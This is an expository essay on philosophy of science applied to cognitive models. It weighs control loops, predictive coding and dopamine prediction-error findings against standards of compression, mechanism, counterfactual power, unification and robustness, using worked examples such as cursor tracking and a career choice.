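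The reversal explains why studies that compare different people can't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that confidence usually does harm. Someone with no confidence may not attempt the task, and a loop whose goal is already set can't represent that. In 2008 Vancouver and two colleagues presented evidence for a combined model, in which people give no time to a goal that seems hopeless, a lot of time to one that seems barely possible, and less as they grow more confident. The loop accounts for the decline, but the jump from no time to a lot of time comes from a separate decision about whether the goal is worth pursuing, which is much closer to expectancy theory.

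### Predictive coding in the cortex

According to predictive coding, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down and lower areas send errors up. If so, recordings should show cells in the lower areas responding strongly to something unexpected and weakly to something expected. Many experiments have found stronger responses to a rare picture in a series of common ones. But repetition also fatigues cells and weakens their response, so a rare picture would get a stronger response even if the brain predicted nothing.

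In 2024 Jacob Westerberg, André Bastos, Alexander Maier and their colleagues reported an experiment that separated the two explanations. They recorded from large numbers of individual cells in several visual areas of the brain in mice and monkeys. The animals repeatedly saw sequences of three identical patterns followed by a different one, until the change at the end was familiar. Occasionally the fourth pattern was the same as the first three, which was now surprising. Tired cells should respond weakly to this repetition, while cells that signal errors should respond strongly.

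The early visual areas responded to the familiar change and hardly at all to the surprising repetition. Signs of surprise appeared mainly in higher areas. This is roughly the opposite of what the usual form of predictive coding implies, since prediction errors should arise low in the hierarchy and travel up. A defender could say that the early areas predict only simple things, such as what the next moment will look like, and that the higher areas predict longer patterns. That is plausible, but then nobody can say what should produce an error in an area without first finding out what that area predicts.

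Shohei Furutachi, Sonja Hofer and their colleagues found clearer effects of expectation in the same year. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor where patterns appeared in a familiar order, but sometimes a new pattern replaced the expected one. Cells in the first visual area of the cortex responded more strongly to the new pattern, and the extra response depended on a particular group of inhibitory cells and on input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The signal was an amplified response to the new pattern, strongest in the cells most selective for it, rather than the difference between the new pattern and the expected one. A brain could use such a signal to direct attention to whatever is new without computing that difference.

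Expectation clearly affects the cortex in at least some conditions. The more specific claim, that the lower areas mainly pass up what is left after subtracting a prediction, has done badly in both experiments. The two teams used different tasks, and a mouse running through a familiar place may have more use for predictions than an animal that only watches a screen. In 2025 a large group of neuroscientists published plans to compare several kinds of surprise in mice through a shared programme at the Allen Institute in Seattle, partly to find out whether one mechanism handles them all.

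In 2023 Friston, Hohwy and Andrew Corcoran also proposed a stricter way to test rival theories: adversarial collaborations in which supporters of each theory write down, before the experiment, how probable each result is on their own theory. This would prevent anyone from deciding afterwards what an early visual area should have predicted.

### Dopamine

The best-known success of reinforcement learning in neuroscience concerns dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Many learning programs estimate how much reward to expect from each situation and correct the estimate with an error:

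error = reward + value of the next situation − value of the present one

Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows. At first the light has no value, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After training the light has a value of 1, so the error is 1 when the light comes on unexpectedly, 0 when the juice arrives, and −1 if the juice doesn't come. Wolfram Schultz had recorded the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired at the juice early in training and at the light later, and they paused when expected juice didn't arrive. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published a comparison of these recordings with the learning rule, which Sutton and others had developed for machines.

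The recordings came before the explanation, but later experiments tested it. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts sugar will learn little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. If dopamine carries the prediction error, then switching on the dopamine cells when the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the light. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues did this in 2013, and the rats learned about the light. In 2020 Will Dabney and others took a newer learning rule, in which some units predict larger rewards than others do, and found the corresponding variety among dopamine cells in mice. Some cells responded to a medium-sized reward as better than expected, and others responded to it as worse.

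These impressive results support particular learning rules. The general claim that animals maximise reward would also have been consistent with the rat learning nothing about the light, because an animal can learn to maximise reward in many other ways.

Free energy theorists have also claimed to explain dopamine. The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright examined that claim in 2017 because dopamine is a central case for anyone who wants one theory of the whole brain. They compared the hypotheses that dopamine produces pleasure, that it makes things seem worth pursuing, and that it carries the error in predicted reward. They concluded that no single hypothesis explained all the evidence, and that scientists should keep several. For instance, rats with almost no dopamine still lick their lips at sugar but won't go and get it, which fits the pursuit hypothesis much better than the pleasure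 hypothesis. Colombo and Wright argued that if the evidence leaves several hypotheses viable, the free energy principle has not unified them. One can restate each hypothesis in the principle's terms, but that doesn't help to choose between them.

If a unifying principle doesn't favour any one account of dopamine, discoveries about dopamine are no evidence for it. It is better to propose a specific account that can be tested against others, as Thomas FitzGerald, Ray Dolan and Friston had already done in 2015. They suggested that dopamine reflects how confident an animal is in its plans, and showed in simulations that such a signal would move from the juice to the light during training, much as the recorded one does. Their account was meant to explain why animals short of dopamine often seem to learn normally but perform badly.

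The two accounts make different predictions about an animal that learns while its dopamine is low and chooses after its dopamine has returned to normal. If dopamine carries the error that drives learning, the animal should choose badly, because it never learned which option was better. If dopamine reflects confidence in a plan, the animal should choose well.

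## How to tell whether a simplified model of cognition is informative

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts of dopamine because each predicts a different choice. For much of what general models are supposed to cover, nobody has designed such an experiment, so people use broader standards instead. Some ask whether a model shortens the description of what people do. Others ask whether its parts exist in the brain, or how many different things it covers. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another, so people can agree on the facts about a control loop and still disagree about whether they have learned anything from it.

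### Counting the bits

The sceptic who asked how a control loop would explain looking for a partner wanted a theory to describe people's behaviour more briefly than a plain record of it. A theory that only restates the data is no shorter than the record, so a shorter description means that the theory has captured some regularity.

For a tracking task, one can estimate the saving. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone does Powers's cursor task for 60 seconds while a computer records the position of their hand 60 times a second, which gives 3,600 samples. A control loop with three adjustable numbers, facing the same disturbance, reproduces the record except for errors with 2 per cent of the original variance. If the errors are bell-shaped and independent of one another, storing them instead of the positions saves

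½ log₂(1/0.02) = 2.8 bits

per sample, or about 10,000 bits for the run. The three adjustable numbers cost only about 18 bits. There is no point in storing a number more exactly than the data can determine it, which with n samples takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits, or 5.9 bits for each number here. The loop's equation also takes up space, perhaps a few hundred bits, but the same equation serves for every run and every person.

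To save space, a model has to give a probability to what a person does next. Recording an event with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits, so a model that raised the probability to one in two would save 2 bits. For someone looking for a partner, "the reference value is having a partner" gives no probability to joining a dating site or moving to a bigger city. To calculate the saving, somebody would first have to specify how the person recognises a suitable partner and which actions they expect to help. Until then the saving is undefined, which is worse for the theory than a small saving.

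The 10,000 bits are also weaker evidence for a loop than they seem, because a rule that the person can't be using saves 12,000. The rule is "put the hand wherever it cancels the disturbance", and the person can't see the disturbance. In Powers's demonstration, the hand mirrored the disturbance with a correlation of about −0.995, so this rule leaves about 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, with no adjustable numbers. A better-fitted loop might save more bits, but the rule would still compress the record very well.

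Hands also move smoothly, so successive samples are far from independent. If the hand typically moves a twentieth of its overall spread between samples, predicting that it will stay where it was a sixtieth of a second ago leaves 0.25 per cent of the variance unexplained and saves 4.3 bits a sample. A fairer comparison would let the loop use the hand's last position too, but credit it only with explaining what smoothness does not.

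Large models do badly by this standard even when they predict well. Centaur's score of 0.44, against 0.56 for the hand-made models, saves 0.17 bits per choice, which would total about 1.9 million bits over all 10.7 million choices in its dataset. But training added about 105 million numbers to the original language model, which would take up 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. This count is too harsh, since many of those numbers could probably be stored much less precisely without affecting the predictions. Still, someone who wants a short theory has good reason to be less impressed by Centaur than someone who wants accurate forecasts.

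### Whether the parts exist

A very short description can be accurate and explain nothing. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of a series of colours that hydrogen emits, in ten-billionths of a metre:

λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4)

Setting n to 3 gives 6,562, which is red, and setting it to 4 gives 4,861, which is blue-green. The formula gives the whole series from one measured number. But Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that it doesn't explain why the colours fall where they do. Similarly, Ptolemy's circles predict where the planets will appear without explaining why they move.

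Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, propose that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if the model's elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism that produces it. A model of a thermostat can meet this kind of requirement because its elements can correspond to the sensor and the switch. Kaplan and Craver also discuss the equation by Haken, Kelso and Bunz for two wagging fingers. Its terms don't stand for any particular parts of the brain, so by this rule it describes the change from one pattern of finger movement to another without explaining it.

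Craver defends the rule on practical grounds, arguing that someone who knows the mechanism behind a pattern can tell when the pattern will break down. He illustrates this with chimpanzees that the psychologist Daniel Povinelli tested with a peanut in a clear tube. The tube had a small trap in its floor, so the animal had to use a stick to push the peanut out of the end away from the trap. Three of the seven chimpanzees learned to do this, apparently by always putting the stick in at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept doing so after Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless.

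A model can name a part that nobody has found. Craver warns about "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they mark a gap in understanding. Powers's term "input function" is a filler term when it refers to whatever produces a signal for "I am winning this match", because nobody has said how the brain computes that signal. The term is harmless when applied to a cruise control, where the input function is a speedometer.

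Slime Mold Time Mold's *What Makes a Mature Science* argues that a science should go beyond proposing a mechanism and list its entities, the properties by which they differ, and the rules by which they interact. In an engine, for example, a gear is an entity and its number of teeth is a property. Adding a box to a flow chart or introducing a new noun doesn't meet this standard. Philo of Byzantium explained fire by atoms of fire in the third century BC, but that explanation led to little further progress.

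By contrast, a good model has consequences that its makers didn't deliberately build in. Their example is the video game *Dwarf Fortress*, whose developer once got a report of dead cats in the taverns. He had written separate code for spilled drink, for creatures that pick up liquids on their feet, and for cats that lick themselves clean. Together, these gave the cats alcohol poisoning. The governor model's prediction that some depressed people overheat is a more modest example, because it follows from the pairing of governors that the bloggers introduced to explain appetite and sleep.

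Slime Mold Time Mold's own theory of psychology also has trouble meeting their standard. They argue that thinking in entities should keep the list of entities short, because any machine has a limited number of kinds of part. But they added a governor for pleasing researchers when hunger couldn't explain all the pizza that study participants ate, and they think there may be thousands of governors. They also concede that natural selection doesn't give biology a manageable list of entities, since it applies to anything that makes varied copies of itself. Natural selection is still one of the most informative ideas in science, so a theory can be worth having even if it doesn't provide such a list.

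A theory can also pass the test and be false. In *The Mind in the Wheel*, Slime Mold Time Mold praise the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who in 1789 treated heat as a fluid whose tiny particles push other particles apart. His model explained why most things expand when they get hotter, and it was definite enough for other chemists to investigate. The bloggers don't mind that the fluid doesn't exist, because they think a model's entities needn't be real as long as they would produce what we see. That is sensible advice for someone starting a science, but someone who wants to know whether governors exist needs Kaplan and Craver's stricter rule.

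### Changing something to see what happens

The philosopher James Woodward judges an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that this ties explanation to our obvious interest in manipulation and control. Craver uses Woodward's standard to defend his own, since knowing the mechanism lets us answer more of these questions.

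It quickly separates the loop from the rule that the hand mirrors the disturbance. Suppose the experimenter doubles the handle's effect, so that the cursor's position is now

C = D + 2H

If the hand still mirrored the disturbance, with H = −D, the cursor would end up at −D, as far from its mark as if nobody had touched the handle. A loop keeps acting until the error has almost gone, so the hand should settle near −D/2. Anyone who has changed the speed setting of a computer mouse knows that the loop's prediction is closer to the truth. If the screen instead goes blank, the mirror rule implies that the hand will keep cancelling the disturbance. A loop can no longer sense the error, so the hand should stop following the disturbance.

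A model that gives many answers is of little use if they are wrong. Centaur produces output for any change that a researcher can describe in words, but it adapted only weakly when Namazova's team swapped the payout rates of two slot machines. A model can also give correct answers to many questions but not to the one we care about. For example, a model of a car's cruise control doesn't explain why the driver chose a particular speed.

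### One equation for many things

General models look best by a standard that the philosopher Kitcher defended in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. On his view, science gives us understanding by reusing the same pattern of reasoning to derive descriptions of many phenomena, which leaves us with fewer facts to accept as basic.

In *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*, Colombo and Hartmann ask what kind of unity there is when one formula fits many experiments. Suppose a block looks 54 millimetres tall and feels 60, and that vision has a variance of 1 and touch a variance of 2. The best estimate weights each signal by its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. Vision therefore gets twice the weight of touch, and the estimate is 56 millimetres. Reliabilities add, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, which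 is lower than for either sense alone.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found in 2002 that people who judge heights by sight and touch come close to following the formula for combining the two optimally, which gives more weight to the more reliable sense. The same formula predicts where people hear a sound when they can also see a likely source for it, such as a ventriloquist's dummy. It also predicts how people reach for a target when an experimenter has shifted the cursor that shows their finger, and it fits how some groups pool their judgements about a faint signal. But a group of people and a visual system are unlikely to share a mechanism. Colombo and Hartmann conclude that the mathematics of probability unifies these cases, and that this doesn't show they have the same kind of cause.

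The formula arguably revealed more about groups when it failed. When two people of similar ability made a joint decision, they did nearly as well as the formula allows. When their abilities differed a lot, the pair did worse than its better member. A model that assumed partners share only how confident they feel fitted these pairs better. In that model, confidence mixes what a person saw with how reliably they see, so the weaker partner has too much influence. Researchers could test this claim about communication by changing what the partners may tell each other.

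A general model unifies different tasks when numbers measured in one task predict results in another. Ernst and Banks measured the variance of people's estimates using sight alone and touch alone, then predicted the variance when people used both, without adjusting any parameters. Supporters of control-loop models have rarely made such predictions across different parts of life. If a person's gain in a tracking task predicted how hard they work to regain lost status, it would be strong evidence for a common design. Without such a link, calling both behaviors control loops tells us only that both involve a goal.

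Colombo and Hartmann think that a shared formula can guide the search for mechanisms. If one equation predicts behaviour in many tasks, neuroscientists have a reason to look for cells that represent its terms, and some have begun to ask how groups of cells might represent uncertainty. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) are more critical in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, where they argue that the Bayesian approach is neither simpler nor more unifying than its rivals.

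Kitcher's standard also has the weakness that it doesn't determine which way an explanation runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the planets. We can use the same laws and the same kinds of premises to derive their future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations are equally unified, but hardly anyone would say that next year's position explains today's. The same problem arises with the free energy principle. We can work out the surprise of a buoy's position from the pull of its mooring, or the pull from the surprise, even though only the mooring holds the buoy in place.

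### Models that are useful although they are false

Every model discussed so far leaves something out, and some make assumptions known to be false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) explained why biologists can't avoid this. A faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Even if we could solve the equations, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

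Levins concluded that modellers have to give up some generality, realism or precision. Biologists who study fisheries often give up generality and make exact forecasts for one species in one place. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, hoping that their false assumptions will cancel out. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two things would be greater. Models of the mind divide in a similar way. The loops that Parker and colleagues fitted to individuals are precise but narrow, and the free energy principle is exact under conditions that no animal fully meets. The governors of *The Mind in the Wheel* cover a great deal but have no units of measurement.

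The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that a model's generality, realism and precision can't always vary separately. For example, adding the delay between eye and hand to a tracking model makes it more realistic and more precise without making it less general, since everybody has such a delay. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology* (Odenbaugh, 2002) defends the trade-off as practical advice for people with limited time and mental capacity. Levins replied that he had noted some tendencies among modellers, and that his critics had turned them into a classification of models.

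His more useful idea is a test of whether a conclusion depends on a model's false assumptions. The modeler builds several models that simplify the problem differently and trusts the conclusions they share. He writes that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In one of his examples, a simple equation for population growth implies that species with a higher rate of increase have smaller populations on average. Adding a term for predators can reverse this result, so biologists shouldn't treat it as a fact about nature.

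The claim that higher gain means less error is fragile in the same way. It follows from the steady-state algebra but fails when high gain makes a loop unstable. The claim that the hand mirrors the disturbance is much more robust because it holds for anything that keeps the cursor still. For the same reason, we can't use it to learn how a person does so. The most robust conclusions from a general model may therefore be the least informative about the brain.

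The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that a very simple model can still explain why many different systems behave alike, by showing that the details in which they differ don't matter. For example, the thermostat's algebra shows that once the gain is large, its exact size barely affects the heating, so a cheap heater and an expensive one respond to the weather in nearly the same way. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that some good explanations in neuroscience are of this kind and don't fit Kaplan and Craver's rule. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) draws on computational neuroscience to raise similar difficulties for the rule.

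Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this kind of explanation may only point out a feature the systems share. The heaters support his objection. Their details don't matter because each has strong feedback that opposes the error, and a heater with weak feedback would leave its room much colder. The simple model therefore makes a claim about what is inside each device, but a very limited one.

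### A thermostat, a cursor and a career

Eliasmith (2010) argues in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain* that noise limits how much information the brain can handle, so computational, dynamical, statistical and control-theoretic descriptions are all powerful enough to capture what it does. He therefore chooses between them by how simply they connect to measurements, how usefully they divide the brain into parts, and how well they account for its variability and show how to intervene in it. He thinks control theory does best.

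His control theory is much richer than a single loop, since it includes any equations in which one part of a system directs another. He is also recommending a language, in which people can write both informative and empty models. We can see this by applying the control loop to three cases.

| Standard | Thermostat | Keeping a cursor still | Choosing a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter description | Yes | Yes, but so do rules with no loop | Nobody can calculate it |
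| Parts that exist | Visible in the device | Feedback, but in unknown cells | No candidates |
| Entities and rules | Complete | Rules for movement, few for perception | Names without rules |
| Answers to "what if" | Many, and exact | Many, for similar tasks | Few in advance |
| Unification | Same design as other controllers | Same equation for different people | Same words only |
| Useful if false | Yes, even if it ignores on-off switching | Yes, even if people act in bursts | Suggests questions to ask |

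A control-loop model is much more informative about tracking a cursor than about choosing a career, largely because the experimenter supplies what the loop needs in the tracking task. The instructions more or less fix the reference value. The screen reduces everything the person has to perceive to one distance, and the handle leaves only one way to change it. Someone choosing a career has to work out what to aim for, what to pay attention to and how to act without help. Good results in tracking tasks therefore show how people behave when somebody else has simplified their problem.

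To make the career model informative, a researcher would have to measure some of the same things. Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to retrain as a teacher. The researcher could show her pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in pay, hours and usefulness, and fit three weights to her choices. If the model gives one job in each pair a probability of 80 per cent, and she chooses that job 80 per cent of the time, the model saves 0.28 bits per choice compared with tossing a coin. After 20 choices it has saved 5.6 bits, but specifying the three weights takes about 6.5 bits, so there is no net saving yet. After 200 choices it has saved 56 bits, and the weights take about 11. She will choose a real career only a few times in her life, so the researcher could never learn the weights from those choices alone.

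This model only ranks jobs, so it isn't a control loop yet. To make it one, the researcher would have to find a variable that the job seeker holds steady. Suppose her reference value for total income is £40,000 a year, and she then inherits £5,000 a year. By the same arithmetic as for an animal given free food, she should now look for a job that pays £35,000, perhaps with shorter hours. Someone who just values each extra pound a little less than the last might also accept lower pay, but would have no particular reason to give up exactly £5,000. If the job seeker still looks for a job that pays £40,000, she isn't controlling her total income, and the researcher could test whether she controls her salary or her standing among her friends instead.

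That would be a small but specific model of one part of her decision. It would still leave out how teaching occurred to her and how she imagines a day in a classroom where she has never taught.

### When a short description and a mechanism disagree

The robotics researcher who defended Powers's theory in 2009 rejected the sceptic's standard. He held that a theory has to show how the world produces what we observe, and that the length of a description does not help us find or judge theories. But he also defended the tracking model by that standard, comparing its few numbers with the one number we need to predict the path of a thrown rock, the strength of gravity.

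Balmer's formula and the mirror rule both support his preference for mechanism, because each gives a very short description of one kind of data without showing what produces it. The sceptic could reply that such a short description can leave out the mechanism only because the data are so narrow. If the record also includes runs with a more sensitive handle and runs with a blank screen, the mirror rule needs an exception for each and the loop doesn't. Similarly, Niels Bohr's later model of the atom let physicists calculate Balmer's constant from known constants such as the electron's charge and mass, and it covered further series of colours. As the data cover more conditions, the shortest description tends to be one that follows the mechanism.

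This largely removes the conflict in principle, but psychologists usually have to judge a model on narrow data. In practice, they can address this by counting the bits needed to encode a record that includes deliberate changes to the task. If a model stops saving bits when the handle's sensitivity changes, it had captured only a pattern specific to the original set-up. Even then, two mechanisms might produce identical behaviour in every task anyone has thought of, and a neuroscientist would have to look inside the brain to tell them apart.

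Other conflicts depend on what the model is for. Slime Mold Time Mold give the example of an insurance company, which needs to know which houses will flood but not why, whereas someone who repairs dishwashers has to know the parts. A hospital forecasting how many nurses will leave next year can likewise use any model that predicts well, even one nobody understands, but a manager who wants to persuade a particular nurse to stay needs to know what that nurse is trying to get or keep. An engineer might build a good robot from control loops even if people turned out to work quite differently.

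The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation is always relative to a question and its context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a "why" question is about why one thing happened rather than some particular alternative. Asking why a nurse became a teacher rather than a doctor is different from asking why she became a teacher rather than staying a nurse, and a model could be enough to answer one question but not the other. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on what counts as relevant, so on his account the positions of the stars could explain when someone died.

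Craver takes a position between them that fits these cases well. Which facts to include, and in how much detail, depends on what we want to know, but whether a given fact makes a difference doesn't depend on our interests. The manager can therefore leave nerve cells out of a model of the nurse without loss. But if the manager says the nurse is holding her income steady, that is a claim about her, and a change in her income could show it is false, however helpful the idea has been in their conversations.
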